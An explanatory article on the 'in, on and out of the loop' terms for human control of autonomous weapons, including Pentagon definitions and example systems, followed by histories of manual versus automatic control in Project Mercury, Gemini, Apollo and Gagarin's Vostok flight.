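# Human control of weapons: in, on and out of the loop, and what happens when operators are locked out

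## The control loop and the three places a human can have in it

Human control of weapons means the part that people keep in starting, directing and stopping attacks when machines do some of the work. The subject predates the current interest in artificial intelligence. Since 1980 the US Navy has had a gun that can find and shoot down incoming missiles by itself, and since 1991 American fighter pilots have carried a missile that switches on its own radar in flight and steers itself to the target. Officers, engineers, lawyers and campaigners usually describe the human part with one of three phrases: a person is *in the loop*, *on the loop* or *out of the loop*. These phrases do not specify whether that person can act in time to change what happens. A responsible operator who cannot is locked out, even if sitting at a working console.

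### From a thermostat to a ship's gun

A control loop is a repeated cycle in which a system senses, decides, acts and senses the result. For example, a household thermostat set to 20 degrees measures the air at 18 and switches on the heating. It keeps measuring as the room warms, and switches the heating off at 20. Engineers call this loop closed because the system measures the effect of each action and uses that measurement to decide the next one. A heater on a timer doesn't measure the room, so it runs for its set time whether the room is cold or not.

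The resident can be in any of three places in this loop. With a plain switch and a thermometer on the wall, she compares the temperature with the one she wants and works the switch herself, so no heat comes until she acts. With a thermostat, the heating starts without her, though she can walk over and turn it off. If she goes on holiday, the heating still starts without her, but she cannot turn it off. The thermostat is the same in the last two cases, and only her ability to reach it differs.

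In a weapon's control loop, the system searches an area, detects an object, identifies it, selects it as a target, fires, and assesses whether the shot worked. If the target is still coming, the cycle starts again. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) quotes the US Navy's description of its Phalanx ship gun as able to do all of this on its own, from search to what the Navy calls kill assessment. People can do all, some or none of these steps. Most of the dispute concerns selecting and firing, which together lead to an engagement, meaning the use of force against one target or one defined group of targets.

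Military writers often mean a different loop, the "observe, orient, decide, act" cycle that the American fighter pilot John Boyd drew up to describe combat. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, points out in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that the engineering use of the term came first, though many people now treat the two as one.

### Where the three phrases came from

DiNapoli traces the vocabulary to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence that M. J. Pedelty wrote for NASA. Pedelty divided control systems into closed loops without a human and systems with "a human in the loop", a division that was enough as long as a person either worked the controls or did not.

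The third position came with machines that could run the whole cycle while someone watched. In a planning passage quoted by Human Rights Watch, the US Air Force predicted that humans would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring how certain decisions were carried out. The attraction was speed. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who commanded the defence of North American airspace, told a Senate committee in 2020 that some of his systems still had a human in the loop, or even a human who "is the loop". He wanted to move to a human on the loop so that machines could do the tasks they do faster.

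*Losing Humanity*, which Human Rights Watch wrote with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic as a case for banning such weapons, gave the three phrases the definitions that later writers cite. With small changes of wording they run as follows:

- **Human in the loop:** the system cannot attack until a person approves or starts the attack.
- **Human on the loop:** the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
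- **Human out of the loop:** once activated, the system attacks with no person able to approve or stop the individual attack.

If the operator is asleep, confused or busy and does nothing, a weapon with a human "in" the loop does not fire, while one with a human "on" the loop does. The words "once activated" matter too, because somebody always switches the weapon on. Human Rights Watch wrote of weapons that fire "without any human input or interaction", which, taken literally, describes nothing in any arsenal. Lawyers took up the terms quickly. Schmitt and Thurnher titled their 2013 article on autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict *Out of the Loop*.

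### The Pentagon's categories

Two days after Human Rights Watch published its report in November 2012, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, the first policy of any country on autonomy in weapons. The directive does not contain the words "in the loop". Human Rights Watch (2013) welcomed it as requiring, for the time being, a human being "in-the-loop" for decisions about lethal force, and many officials have since described it the same way. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, says that these officials are mistaken and that the words were left out deliberately. Before the rewrite, the Washington think tank CSIS had made the same correction in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. For nuclear weapons, however, the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review does promise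 a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use them.

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current Department of Defense directive, sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target rather than by the operator's place in a loop. A *semi-autonomous* weapon system is one that, once activated, is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may still find and track candidates, rank them, time the shot and home in on the target. An *autonomous* weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. One type, the *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon system, gives operators the means to intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The 2012 text called this type "human-supervised". The 2023 text also dropped the word "human"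 before "operator", as Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed, but it defines an operator as a person, so the change seems to make little difference.

Semi-autonomous weapons correspond roughly to a human in the loop, operator-supervised weapons to a human on the loop, and the remaining autonomous weapons to a human out of the loop. In a briefing on the first directive, Human Rights Watch (2013) matched the supervised and unsupervised kinds in this way, but warned that the Pentagon's "autonomous" covers both. The match is also inexact because the semi-autonomous class includes missiles that nobody can stop after launch. The definition of operator-supervised weapons concerns the amount of damage done before the operator steps in, so a system could shoot at one wrong target first and still fit the definition.

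The meaning of "specific target group" matters a good deal. The Pentagon's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, a particular formation of tanks and a particular flotilla; a model of tank or aircraft does not qualify. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, gives a borderline case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation sighted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. The definition does not make clear whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks, or whether it would still be attacking something a person selected. Tan wrote this in July 2026, while the Pentagon was conducting a 90-day review of the directive. The directive does not bind other governments, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed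 definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems.

### Four weapons on the scale

The crew of a remotely piloted armed drone, who may be on the other side of the world, watch its video, and a person makes the final decision to fire. Human Rights Watch counts the drone as a weapon with a human in the loop, and under the directive it is semi-autonomous. But even a modest drone may fly back to base by itself after a malfunction. The crew is then out of the loop for flying but still in the loop for firing.

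Phalanx is a radar-directed, six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun that fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute and serves as a ship's last defence against missiles and aircraft. Horowitz explains that a person normally controls it directly, but the operator switches it to an automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person can track and engage. This moves the operator from in the loop to on the loop, and a single act of permission then covers every shot until someone turns the mode off. Horowitz sees human judgment both in that act and in the commander's order to use the system. The directive exempts defensive weapons like Phalanx, which are supervised by an operator and aimed at objects, from the extra review that other autonomous weapons must pass.

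A fire-and-forget missile needs no guidance from the aircraft that launched it once its seeker has taken over. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024), a magazine essay, uses the example of the American AMRAAM, which homes by radar. The pilot finds an aircraft on the fighter's radar, establishes that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a preset volume of space, turns on its radar, picks up the target and calculates the best course to hit it. A human is in this loop only if the loop includes the pilot's decision to release the missile as well as the interception.

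The Pentagon classes such missiles as semi-autonomous only if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker, when it switches on, can detect only targets an operator selected. The classification therefore depends partly on how people use the missile. If a crew fired the same missile into a crowded sky with no particular aircraft in mind, it would be hard to say that an operator had selected the target.

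Loitering munitions make this gap much longer. A loitering munition is a small expendable aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until a target appears, then dives into it. Tan's examples include the American Switchblade 600 and the Israeli Harpy, which give their operators very different degrees of control. The operator of a Switchblade watches its video, picks the target and can call off the dive. The original Harpy homes on the emissions of air-defence radars, and its users choose an area and a type of target but not the individual radar. Under the American definition, that choice is too general to count as selection, so the Harpy counts as autonomous. If its users launched it at one radar station whose position they already knew, with no other in reach, the case for calling it semi-autonomous would be about as strong as for the air-to-air missile.

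| Weapon | What a person decides | What runs without a person's approval | Pentagon category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted armed drone | The target and the shot | Some flying, such as a return to base | Semi-autonomous |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | When to switch the mode on and off | Each selection and each burst of fire | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Radar-homing missile (AMRAAM) | The target and the launch | The final search and the interception | Semi-autonomous, if tactics keep other aircraft out of the seeker's view |
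| Loitering munition with video link (Switchblade 600) | The target, and whether to break off | Holding the target during the dive | Semi-autonomous |
| Loitering munition that seeks radars (Harpy) | The area, the type of target and the launch | The choice of the individual radar, and the attack | Autonomous |

### What the person is there to do

The human's place in the loop matters in large part because international humanitarian law imposes three duties on the people who plan and carry out attacks. Distinction requires them to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precaution requires them to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare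 civilians, and to cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that no robot could manage distinction, because telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter requires understanding the intentions behind the person's actions. British Air Chief Marshal Brian Burridge, whom DiNapoli quotes, said that under the law the human at the end of the delivery chain is expected to make the last assessment of proportionality. With a missile that nobody can recall, the human has to make that assessment before launch.

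### A position and not a degree of control

The labels describe where a person stands in relation to the machine's cycle, but not whether that person can carry out the duties of the position. DiNapoli writes that, for the purposes of the loop, it makes no difference whether the human is awake or asleep at the switch. Someone who presses a button each time a red light comes on is in the loop, and so is someone who studies the picture for ten minutes and refuses. He cites a law review article in which Crootof, Kaminski and Price identify nine roles for humans in automated decisions. A person in any of these roles counts equally as a human in the loop, whether they are there to correct errors, slow the process down, take the blame or keep a job in existence.

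His military example is C-RAM, the land-based version of Phalanx, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, so there is nominally a human in the loop, but the time available is so short that some commentators would call the human out of the loop. Human Rights Watch, which fixed the three labels, had already applied the term "fully autonomous" in its 2012 report both to weapons out of the loop and to those on the loop whose supervision is too limited to have any effect. Leins, in *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”*, doubts that a person on the loop will usually have the capacity to pause, question and stop the machine. She contrasts this person with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a missile warning to be false and did not report it as an attack.

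Whether a human is in the loop also depends on which loop is meant. DiNapoli gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. The driver is in the loop if it includes steering and the decision to switch the system on, but on the loop if it includes only the control of speed and distance. The same question arises with the uncrewed "loyal wingman" that the US Air Force is developing to fly with a fighter whose pilot, in the words of a former Air Force secretary, is "calling plays". Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, regards a human who gives only the initial order as out of the loop. James Baker, who wrote a book on AI and national security, holds that a human is always in the loop, because a human wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine. Commercial contracts can be unclear in the same way. Transformer's *What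 you need to know about autonomous weapons* says that, without the full text of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, it is hard to tell what humans will be "in the loop" for.

Another complaint is that the picture focuses on the person at the controls and leaves out the people who designed them. After the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* hit a tanker near Singapore in 2017 and ten sailors died, the Navy blamed the crew, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. The *Providence* essay and DiNapoli both object that the vocabulary starts from the machine and fits a human around it. The essay adds that planners should first decide the human's task, then ask where a machine could help.

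Horowitz wants to drop the "loop" terms for a different reason. He thinks they imply continuous human oversight of each shot, which existing conventional weapons don't have either, and he would rather speak of the human who is responsible for the use of force. He is right about missiles, but a human is responsible for the use of every weapon in the table above, so his phrase doesn't distinguish the Switchblade, whose operator can call off the dive, from the Harpy. Horowitz is arguing for faster adoption of autonomous weapons, so he may not mind losing that distinction.

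The case for keeping the three phrases is modest but, on the whole, convincing. Even DiNapoli accepts that they suit a single, isolated and well-defined cycle. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that autonomy is eroding the loop, but still builds its model on it. The proposed replacements are no more exact. Tan finds the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" and its rival, "meaningful human control", equally ambiguous, and Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, calls the word "meaningful" too vague to be of practical use. The loop terms at least specify whether an attack will go ahead if the operator does nothing, provided that the speaker names the function and the moment. For example, "the pilot is in the loop for the choice of target until launch, and out of it afterwards" is a claim that an engineer can check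 against the missile. The terms don't specify how long the pilot had to choose or how much the pilot could see, so someone has to establish those facts separately for each weapon.

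## American astronauts and the fight for manual control

Engineers and pilots in Project Mercury, the first American programme to put people in space, argued for years about how much of the flying the astronaut should do, and six crewed flights then tested their arguments. NASA dates the project from 7 October 1958 to the end of Gordon Cooper's 34-hour flight about four and two-thirds years later. The capsule could complete a mission with nobody at the controls, but the seven astronauts, all military test pilots, wanted to fly it.

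The standard account is *This New Ocean*, a NASA history by Loyd Swenson, James Grimwood and Charles Alexander. It reports long arguments inside the Space Task Group, the NASA team that ran Mercury, over whether the man should be "in the loop" or "out of the loop" for various tasks. If members of the group used those words in 1959, they did so six years before the NASA review to which DiNapoli traces the phrase. But the book came out in 1966, so the wording may be the historians' own.

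### Why the capsule could fly without a pilot

Mercury used two missiles built as weapons. The Army's Redstone launched the two short suborbital flights, and the Air Force's Atlas, an intercontinental missile, launched the four orbital ones. The Task Group's engineers knew aircraft better than rockets and did not trust either missile. *Man-Rating the Machines*, the three historians' chapter on the second half of 1959, notes that the group gave first priority to a means of escape. In April 1959 a small rocket on a tower lifted a full-size model of the capsule off the ground, as it would have to if a booster threatened to explode on the pad. "Man-rating" meant making a missile safe enough for a person, and the historians use the word for all the work that went into a completely automatic system.

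Joachim Kuettner, who led the Redstone work at the Army's missile agency in Huntsville, Alabama, had worked with both aircraft and missiles, and he traced the dispute to a difference between the two fields. In aviation, he wrote, the man aboard needs protection as a passenger but is also an integral part of the machine, and his decisions probably do more than anything else for his own safety. Aircraft designers had therefore never seen a need for a fully automatic escape system. Missile designers had spent twenty years on accuracy and range, which required automatic controls. They had no reason to save the payload, because a warhead is useful only on its target, and they even accepted missiles that flip over and break up when the engine loses thrust. Kuettner compared replacing the warhead with a cabin to switching a train between parallel tracks at the last moment, with some risk of derailment.

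Throughout 1959 the Huntsville engineers thought of the astronaut as an "occupant" or "passenger". Fred Brandner's proposal that June for the Redstone followed from this view. A missile had far too many parts that could fail for engineers to put a sensor on each, but many failures had the same effects, so Brandner proposed to measure only three things: the missile's attitude (the direction it pointed) and rate of turn, its electrical supply, and the pressure in its combustion chamber. If any of these went outside its limits, the capsule would separate and come down by parachute, regardless of the astronaut's judgment. Richard White, an electronics engineer, made the first designs of a similar system for the Atlas. He recalled doing so after imagining himself one Sunday sitting on top of the missile.

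The case for automating the launch was hard to dispute. In Smithsonian magazine's *The Astronaut Question*, the Boeing engineer Michael Burghardt explains that a rocket's thrust is so great that a small mistake at manual controls would easily send it off course. Spacecraft have almost always flown to orbit automatically. The case for automating the rest of the flight rested more on ignorance, because nobody knew in 1959 how well a person could work in weightlessness. Some specialists in space medicine wanted to fly a long series of animals first. NASA planned to fly the capsule without a man before risking one, so every function had to work automatically. Soviet engineers went further and put a lock on Yuri Gagarin's manual controls.

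### The argument over the pilot

John Pierce, research chief at Bell Telephone Laboratories and one of the originators of the communications satellite, argued for automation. He said that all NASA needed to ruin a mission was "a skilled space pilot with his hands itching for the controls". Inside the project, flight controllers and electronics engineers who had directed supersonic interceptors from the ground trusted the remote control of automatic weapons. They were the least willing to give astronauts an override, meaning the power to replace or cancel what the automation is doing.

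Other test pilots attacked the project from the opposite side, sneering at the astronauts as "Spam-in-a-can", as Roger Highfield recalls in the Washington Examiner's *Man vs. machine* (2018). In January 1959, Homer Boushey, an Air Force general, had likewise called for "piloted" spacecraft, in which someone works the controls and directs the vehicle, rather than merely "manned" ones, which take a person along to see how he reacts. Task Group officials felt obliged to reply that they had never intended the astronauts to be passive passengers. Most of the group's engineers had come from aeronautical research, and they usually favored giving the astronaut as active a role as possible.

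On 9 October 1959 Donald Slayton, one of the seven, took the dispute to the Society of Experimental Test Pilots in Los Angeles. He described an engineer who had said, half seriously, that Mercury would be far simpler without "the bloody astronaut", and a military man who had wondered whether a trained chimpanzee or the village idiot might do as well as a test pilot. Slayton told the engineer that if you eliminate the astronaut, man has no place in space, which is true but assumes what the engineer was questioning. He gave the military man a better answer, saying that test pilots are trained to collect as much valid data as they can in little time and under bad conditions, and that nobody would give the first flight of the new B-70 bomber to a fresh graduate of flying school. He also told his audience frankly that if non-pilots could do the job, pilots would soon be dinosaurs.

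Christopher Kraft, the chief flight director, had spoken just before Slayton and had not given his own opinion of the astronaut's role. Years later he wrote that the designers had made Mercury automatic because they did not know what a man could do. He said their philosophy then "changed 180 degrees" because success came to depend on the man backing up equipment that could fail. Bill Barry, NASA's chief historian, quoted by Highfield, thinks the astronauts' image of themselves counted for more than any debate about reliability. He says they had influence because NASA had presented them to the public as heroes before any of them had flown.

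The early record partly supports Barry. According to *Seven Astronauts-In-Training*, another chapter of the NASA history, each astronaut took charge of an engineering specialty. Virgil Grissom had the attitude controls, and John Glenn the cockpit layout. Ohio State University Libraries' *The Friendship 7 hand controller* lists among the astronauts' first requests a stick that would let them turn the capsule about all three axes if the automatic system failed. They asked for it before any flight had shown a need for it. But Highfield also notes that the designers had provided manual controls from the beginning, in case of a malfunction. The astronauts therefore enlarged a role that already existed, and Kraft probably overstated the change when he put it at 180 degrees.

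### Four ways to point the capsule

An astronaut in orbit could turn the capsule, but he could change its path only by firing the three retrorockets that slowed it for the return to Earth. These worked as intended only if the capsule was tilted at 34 degrees to the horizontal and was not turned to either side. If it was misaligned when they fired, it would land many miles off target.

The capsule had four control modes. In the first, the *automatic stabilization and control system*, gyroscopes measured the capsule's attitude, and horizon scanners corrected the gyroscopes. The system compared this reading with the intended attitude, then fired small hydrogen peroxide thrusters to remove the difference. This is a closed loop like the thermostat's, but it controls angle instead of temperature. The system let the capsule drift by about eight degrees in orbit to save fuel, but held it within one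 degree for retrofire.

In *fly-by-wire* the astronaut took over from the sensors and electronics but still used the automatic system's thrusters and fuel. Moving the stick a quarter of the way fired thrusters with one pound of thrust, and moving it three-quarters of the way fired thrusters with 24 pounds. Most of the astronauts preferred this mode in orbit, where it was precise and used little fuel.

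*Manual proportional* control bypassed more of the automatic system. It had its own fuel tank, and thrust increased as the astronaut moved the stick further, but the thrusters responded slowly and were hard to use for fine adjustments. Under *rate command*, the fourth mode, the stick set how fast the capsule turned, and electronics fired the thrusters to reach and hold that rate. This worked well against swaying during re-entry but used a lot of fuel.

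| Control mode | What the astronaut did | What he overrode | What he still depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Chose a setting and watched | Nothing | Gyroscopes, horizon scanners, electronics, automatic thrusters and fuel |
| Rate command | Set the speed of turn | The automatic choice of attitude | Electronics that held the speed he set |
| Fly-by-wire | Switched thrusters on and off | Automatic sensors and electronics | Automatic thrusters and fuel |
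| Manual proportional | Varied the thrust with the stick | The whole automatic system | A separate fuel supply and slow thrusters |

The astronaut's choice of mode therefore depended on which part had failed. If a sensor was bad, he could use fly-by-wire, but if the automatic tank was empty, he needed manual proportional. He could also leave two modes on together, which NASA called double authority. That gave him more thrust but drained both tanks. Separate switches and buttons let him override the automatic sequence of events, for example by firing the retrorockets or releasing a parachute himself.

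### Glenn and the failed thruster

John Glenn became the first American in orbit on 20 February 1962. In the two months before, he had spent almost 60 hours in a simulator, flying 70 practice missions and dealing with 189 failures. Towards the end of his first orbit, the capsule began to drift to the right. In the radio transcript on Spacelog, Glenn told the ground that it was turning at about one degree per second until it reached about 20 degrees. The automatic system then swung it back to zero and the drift began again.

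A one-pound thruster had stopped working. It recovered after about twenty minutes, but the thruster on the opposite side then failed for good. Glenn tried different control modes to see which used the least fuel, and controlled the capsule himself for most of the two remaining orbits. NASA engineers later concluded that an empty capsule would have kept drifting and using its large thrusters to swing back until it ran short of fuel, forcing controllers to end the flight early.

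Swenson, Grimwood and Alexander recall in *Mercury Mission Accomplished*, their chapter on Glenn's flight, that a sticking fuel valve had cut short the previous mission, which carried a chimpanzee named Enos. Glenn had a similar fault but completed all three planned orbits. This is the closest the Mercury record comes to an experiment comparing flights with and without a pilot.

His re-entry made a weaker case for manual control. Flying by hand had used considerably more fuel than a working automatic system would have. After the peak of the deceleration, the capsule swung more than ten degrees to either side, and Glenn could not steady it manually. He switched on the automatic damping, which helped until both fuel tanks were empty. The second ran out 51 seconds before the first parachute opened. Engineers who studied the data found that only about half of the thrust pulses he had commanded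 opposed the capsule's motion. The others reinforced the swing or had no net effect.

The most dangerous moment of the flight depended on the heat shield, not on Glenn's flying. An instrument reading on the ground suggested that the shield had come loose. While controllers deliberated, one tracking station after another asked Glenn to confirm the position of a switch, without telling him why. He worked out the reason from the questions. Although he had every control the capsule offered, he went most of two orbits without information on which his life might depend. Kraft and Walter Williams, the director of the operation, made the final decision to leave the spent retrorocket pack in place, since its straps might hold the shield on. The shield held, and before the next flight engineers rewired the sensing switches so that no single switch could produce the signal.

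### Carpenter's overshoot

Scott Carpenter's flight on 24 May 1962 is the best evidence for Pierce's side. He had a crowded list of experiments and more manual manoeuvres than Glenn. He accidentally fired the large thrusters six times. After two orbits he had 42 per cent of the fuel left in one tank and 45 per cent in the other. A post on the space-history site collectSPACE quotes his admission that the view "lured me into an unwise expenditure of fuel early in the flight". Highfield adds that Carpenter covered the low-fuel warning light with tape.

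To save his remaining fuel, Carpenter let the capsule drift for most of the third orbit. As a result, he did not properly check the automatic system before he needed it. The scanner that measured pitch, the capsule's tilt up or down, was wrong by about 20 degrees. When he switched the system on near Hawaii to prepare for retrofire, it would not hold the right attitude. He was already behind with his checklist because he had been investigating bright particles outside the window, which turned out to be frost from the hull. He changed to fly-by-wire in a hurry, forgot to turn off the manual system, and burned fuel from both tanks for about ten minutes.

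The capsule also had an interlock, a circuit that blocked automatic retrofire unless the sensors showed the correct attitude. A false reading from the scanner could make it block the rockets even when the capsule was pointing correctly. From the California tracking station, Alan Shepard asked Carpenter whether he had bypassed the interlock. Carpenter threw the bypass switch and fired the rockets by hand.

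Carpenter came down about 250 miles beyond the target. The capsule was pointed about 25 degrees too far to the right during the burn, which accounted for about 175 of those miles. The rockets fired three seconds late, which added about 15, and their thrust was about three per cent low, which added another 60. He then waited three hours in a life raft for a helicopter.

NASA concluded that the scanner was the only failure that threatened the mission and that the pilot had adequately compensated for it. This is generous, since most of the overshoot came from an attitude that he set himself. But the historians judge that he might have landed even farther off if he had not bypassed the interlock and fired by hand. Wasting fuel earlier contributed only indirectly, by making him drift through the hour in which he might have found the fault. When he came within range of Hawaii, he still had more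 than 40 per cent in each tank, which Kraft thought quite enough. Kraft was furious all the same and, according to Highfield, kept him off later missions.

Carpenter recommended that NASA find a way to shut off the large thrusters, and later capsules had a switch that let the pilot lock them out during fly-by-wire. Using the switch reduced the pilot's control over the capsule, but the pilot chose when to use it and could reverse it.

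### Cooper without the automatic system

Walter Schirra flew the next mission almost without incident. It was the only one of the four orbital flights on which the automatic system handled retrofire alone, as planned, but Schirra saved fuel by turning the capsule around manually. Each capsule had to make this turn after separating from the rocket, so that it faced the right way for its return. The automatic system had used 5.8 pounds of fuel for the turn on Glenn's flight. Carpenter used 1.6 pounds doing it by hand, and Schirra used 0.3 pounds by turning slowly with the small thrusters.

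On the last flight, on 15 and 16 May 1963, Cooper lost the automatic system altogether. A relay meant to close at the first trace of deceleration closed while he was still in orbit and put the system into re-entry mode. Soon afterwards the system lost power, and the instruments that showed the capsule's attitude stopped working. Engineers had already removed the periscope and the rate-command mode from this capsule. Cooper was left with fly-by-wire, manual proportional control, the dials that showed how fast the capsule was turning, and the window.

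Cooper used the last night pass to line the capsule up by the stars and the clouds, so it was close to the correct attitude well before he had to fire. During the 22-second burn he looked back and forth between the window and the dials, shading his eyes with his left hand to read them. The capsule strayed by at most nine degrees in pitch and five to the side, and he landed accurately. During re-entry he turned on a large thruster by accident, and at peak deceleration the force briefly pulled his arm off the stick. Carpenter had been just as willing to take over, but he discovered his fault with minutes left, while Cooper knew about his in time to prepare.

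When NASA engineers reviewed the four orbital flights, they judged that only Schirra's would have gone normally with nobody aboard. Glenn's would have ended early, Carpenter's capsule could not have fired its rockets from the right attitude, and Cooper's would not have re-entered successfully. This is strong evidence that Mercury needed its pilots, but the engineers were judging a capsule built to carry a person. Designers of an uncrewed capsule could have left out the seat, the window and the oxygen, and used some of the saved weight for a second set of sensors. The engineers recommended automating tasks that were monotonous or beyond human ability, and advised designers to plan for manual operation from the start.

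### Sharing control on the way to the Moon

The two-man Gemini capsules soon gave the pilots another argument for manual control. In March 1966 a stuck thruster sent Gemini 8 into an accelerating spin while Neil Armstrong and David Scott were out of radio contact with mission control. They stopped it with a separate set of thrusters meant for re-entry, seconds before they would have blacked out, according to Smithsonian magazine. As in Mercury, the override worked because it did not depend on the part that had failed.

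By the time of Apollo, the astronauts themselves were asking for more automation. A spacecraft had to rotate slowly on the way to the Moon so that the Sun would not overheat one side, and the Apollo 8 crew suggested automating the rotation so that all three could sleep at once. Michael Collins, who stayed in orbit during the first landing, advised NASA after the flight to automate a job that had required him to type hundreds of digits into the guidance computer without an error.

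On all six landings the crews used considerable manual control in the last minutes of the approach, but it was less direct than in Mercury. In normal flight the movements of the commander's stick went to the guidance computer, which calculated which thrusters to fire and for how long. In the mode that the commanders used near the surface, the computer also ran the main engine to hold a steady rate of descent, and each click of a switch raised or lowered that rate by one foot per second. If the commander looked out of the window and saw boulders where the computer was heading, he could fly on to smoother ground while the computer kept the lander balanced.

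The commander was in the loop for choosing the landing place and the speed of descent, but out of it for each thruster firing. Neither he nor the computer could have landed as well alone, because the computer could not detect boulders. Dust blown up by the engine also hid the ground from the commander in the final seconds, and Apollo 15 came to rest across the rim of a crater, tilted and with a damaged engine bell.

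The commander's orders normally passed through the computer, so a computer failure could have locked him out. The designers gave the crew ways to abandon the landing. The crew could push a button for a fully automatic return to the spacecraft in orbit. If the main computer failed, they would have had to give up the landing, but a second, simpler guidance system on the lander could still take them back up.

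## The lock on Gagarin's controls and the Soviet dispute over automation

Vostok, the Soviet spacecraft in which Yuri Gagarin circled the Earth on 12 April 1961, had a manual orientation system that he could not use without a three-digit code. The system let a pilot turn the capsule to the correct attitude before the retrorocket fired. Automatic equipment normally did this, and Sergei Korolev, whose design bureau built Vostok, wanted Gagarin to watch the instruments and touch nothing.

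### A code in an envelope

The engineers added the lock because nobody knew how weightlessness would affect a person's mind. Oleg Ivanovsky, who oversaw the construction and launch of Vostok, recalls these "wild fears" in Isachenkov's *First Man in Space* (2011), a newspaper article for the flight's fiftieth anniversary. A cosmonaut who lost his reason might override a working autopilot and point the capsule the wrong way. Engineers had already seen the result of that mistake in May 1960, when an uncrewed Vostok fired its retrorocket in the wrong direction and went into a higher orbit instead of coming down, according to Oberg's *Man and Woman in Space* (1981).

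If the autopilot failed again, a sane pilot would need the code quickly. Oberg writes that doctors at the control centre offered to radio it to Gagarin, and that Korolev objected because the radio was more likely to fail than the autopilot. Siddiqi's *Challenge to Apollo* (2000), a NASA history, records that on 8 April, four days before the launch, members of the commission in charge proposed putting the code in a sealed envelope in the cabin. The envelope would let Gagarin decide when to take over, instead of leaving that decision to people on the ground.

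The historian Slava Gerovitch reports in *Human-Machine Issues in the Soviet Space Program* that two people independently told Gagarin the code before launch, so that he would not waste time opening the envelope in an emergency. Ivanovsky says that he was one of them. He whispered "1-2-5" as he escorted Gagarin to the capsule, and Gagarin smiled and said that his instructor had already told him. At launch, therefore, the lock could delay Gagarin only for as long as it took him to enter three digits. Oberg gives the code as 1-4-5, but Ivanovsky was there, so his version is probably right.

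The flight supported Korolev's doubts about the radio. The Space Review's *Declassified documents offer a new perspective on Yuri Gagarin’s flight* notes that the short-range voice link ended about 23 minutes after launch. On short wave, two ground stations heard nothing from Gagarin, a third talked with him for four minutes, and Moscow had contact for about one minute. That last contact ended roughly ten minutes before the retrorocket fired, so nobody could have read him a code if the autopilot had failed in that time.

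Planners had chosen an orbit low enough that air resistance would bring the capsule down within a week if the retrorocket did not fire, and Gagarin had supplies for ten days. But an upper stage burned too long and, without his knowledge, left him in a higher orbit, from which the capsule would have taken about thirty days to fall. If the automatic orientation had failed, the manual system would have been his best chance of coming home alive.

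The automatic controls worked, and the danger came from a part of the descent that Gagarin could not have controlled even with the code. The capsule failed to separate on time from its instrument module, and the two tumbled towards the atmosphere together. They separated about ten minutes late. In their *Preliminary Report on the Results of the Launch of the Third Vostok-3a*, Korolev, Bushuyev and Tikhonravov (1961) credit the separation to an emergency system that reacted to heat. They also report that Gagarin could see the horizon and the movement of the ground clearly in the optical sight, so a pilot could have used it to orient the capsule by hand.

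### Why Vostok flew itself

Even with the controls unlocked, Gagarin would have had much less to do than an American astronaut. Vostok's control panel had 4 switches and 35 indicators, while Mercury's had 56 switches and 76 indicators. In an emergency, a cosmonaut could orient the capsule and fire the retrorocket. An astronaut could also separate his capsule from the booster, activate the escape system, and drop a failed parachute to release the spare.

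Soviet designers usually explain the difference by weight. Their rocket could lift a 4.5-ton spacecraft when the Americans could launch only 1.3 to 1.8 tons, so they could install several sets of automatic equipment, while the Americans had to leave some work to the astronaut. Gerovitch replies that this explains only why Mercury needed its pilot to do so much. The Soviet engineers could have used the spare weight for better manual controls, but they used it for duplicate automatic equipment because, as they admitted, the equipment they received was too unreliable to use singly. The later American Gemini capsule weighed almost a ton less than Vostok, yet carried a radar and a digital computer that Vostok lacked.

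Weight did matter in at least one Soviet project. The lunar lander that Korolev's bureau began in the 1960s could weigh only about a third as much as Apollo's, so its designers gave the cosmonaut many more tasks. To save the weight of docking equipment, they planned for him to spacewalk between the lander and the orbiting ship.

Cosmonauts preferred to blame the engineers' background for the reliance on automation. Valentina Ponomareva, who trained as a cosmonaut and later wrote about the programme's history, argued that American spacecraft grew out of aviation and Soviet ones out of artillery and rocketry, whose specialists had never dealt with a person on board. Joachim Kuettner had drawn a similar contrast among the engineers of Mercury. But the people in Korolev's bureau did not fit this explanation well. Korolev himself had designed and tested gliders, and two of his deputies had been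 prominent aircraft designers. In 1963 one of them, Pavel Tsybin, argued for exploring the Moon with automatic craft, while the rocket engineer Mikhail Tikhonravov, who had also wanted Vostok's controls to be completely manual, insisted on piloted ones. When Ponomareva noticed that Vostok's hand controller had yaw and roll in unfamiliar places, her colleagues told her that "artillerymen" had built it, although aviation specialists had.

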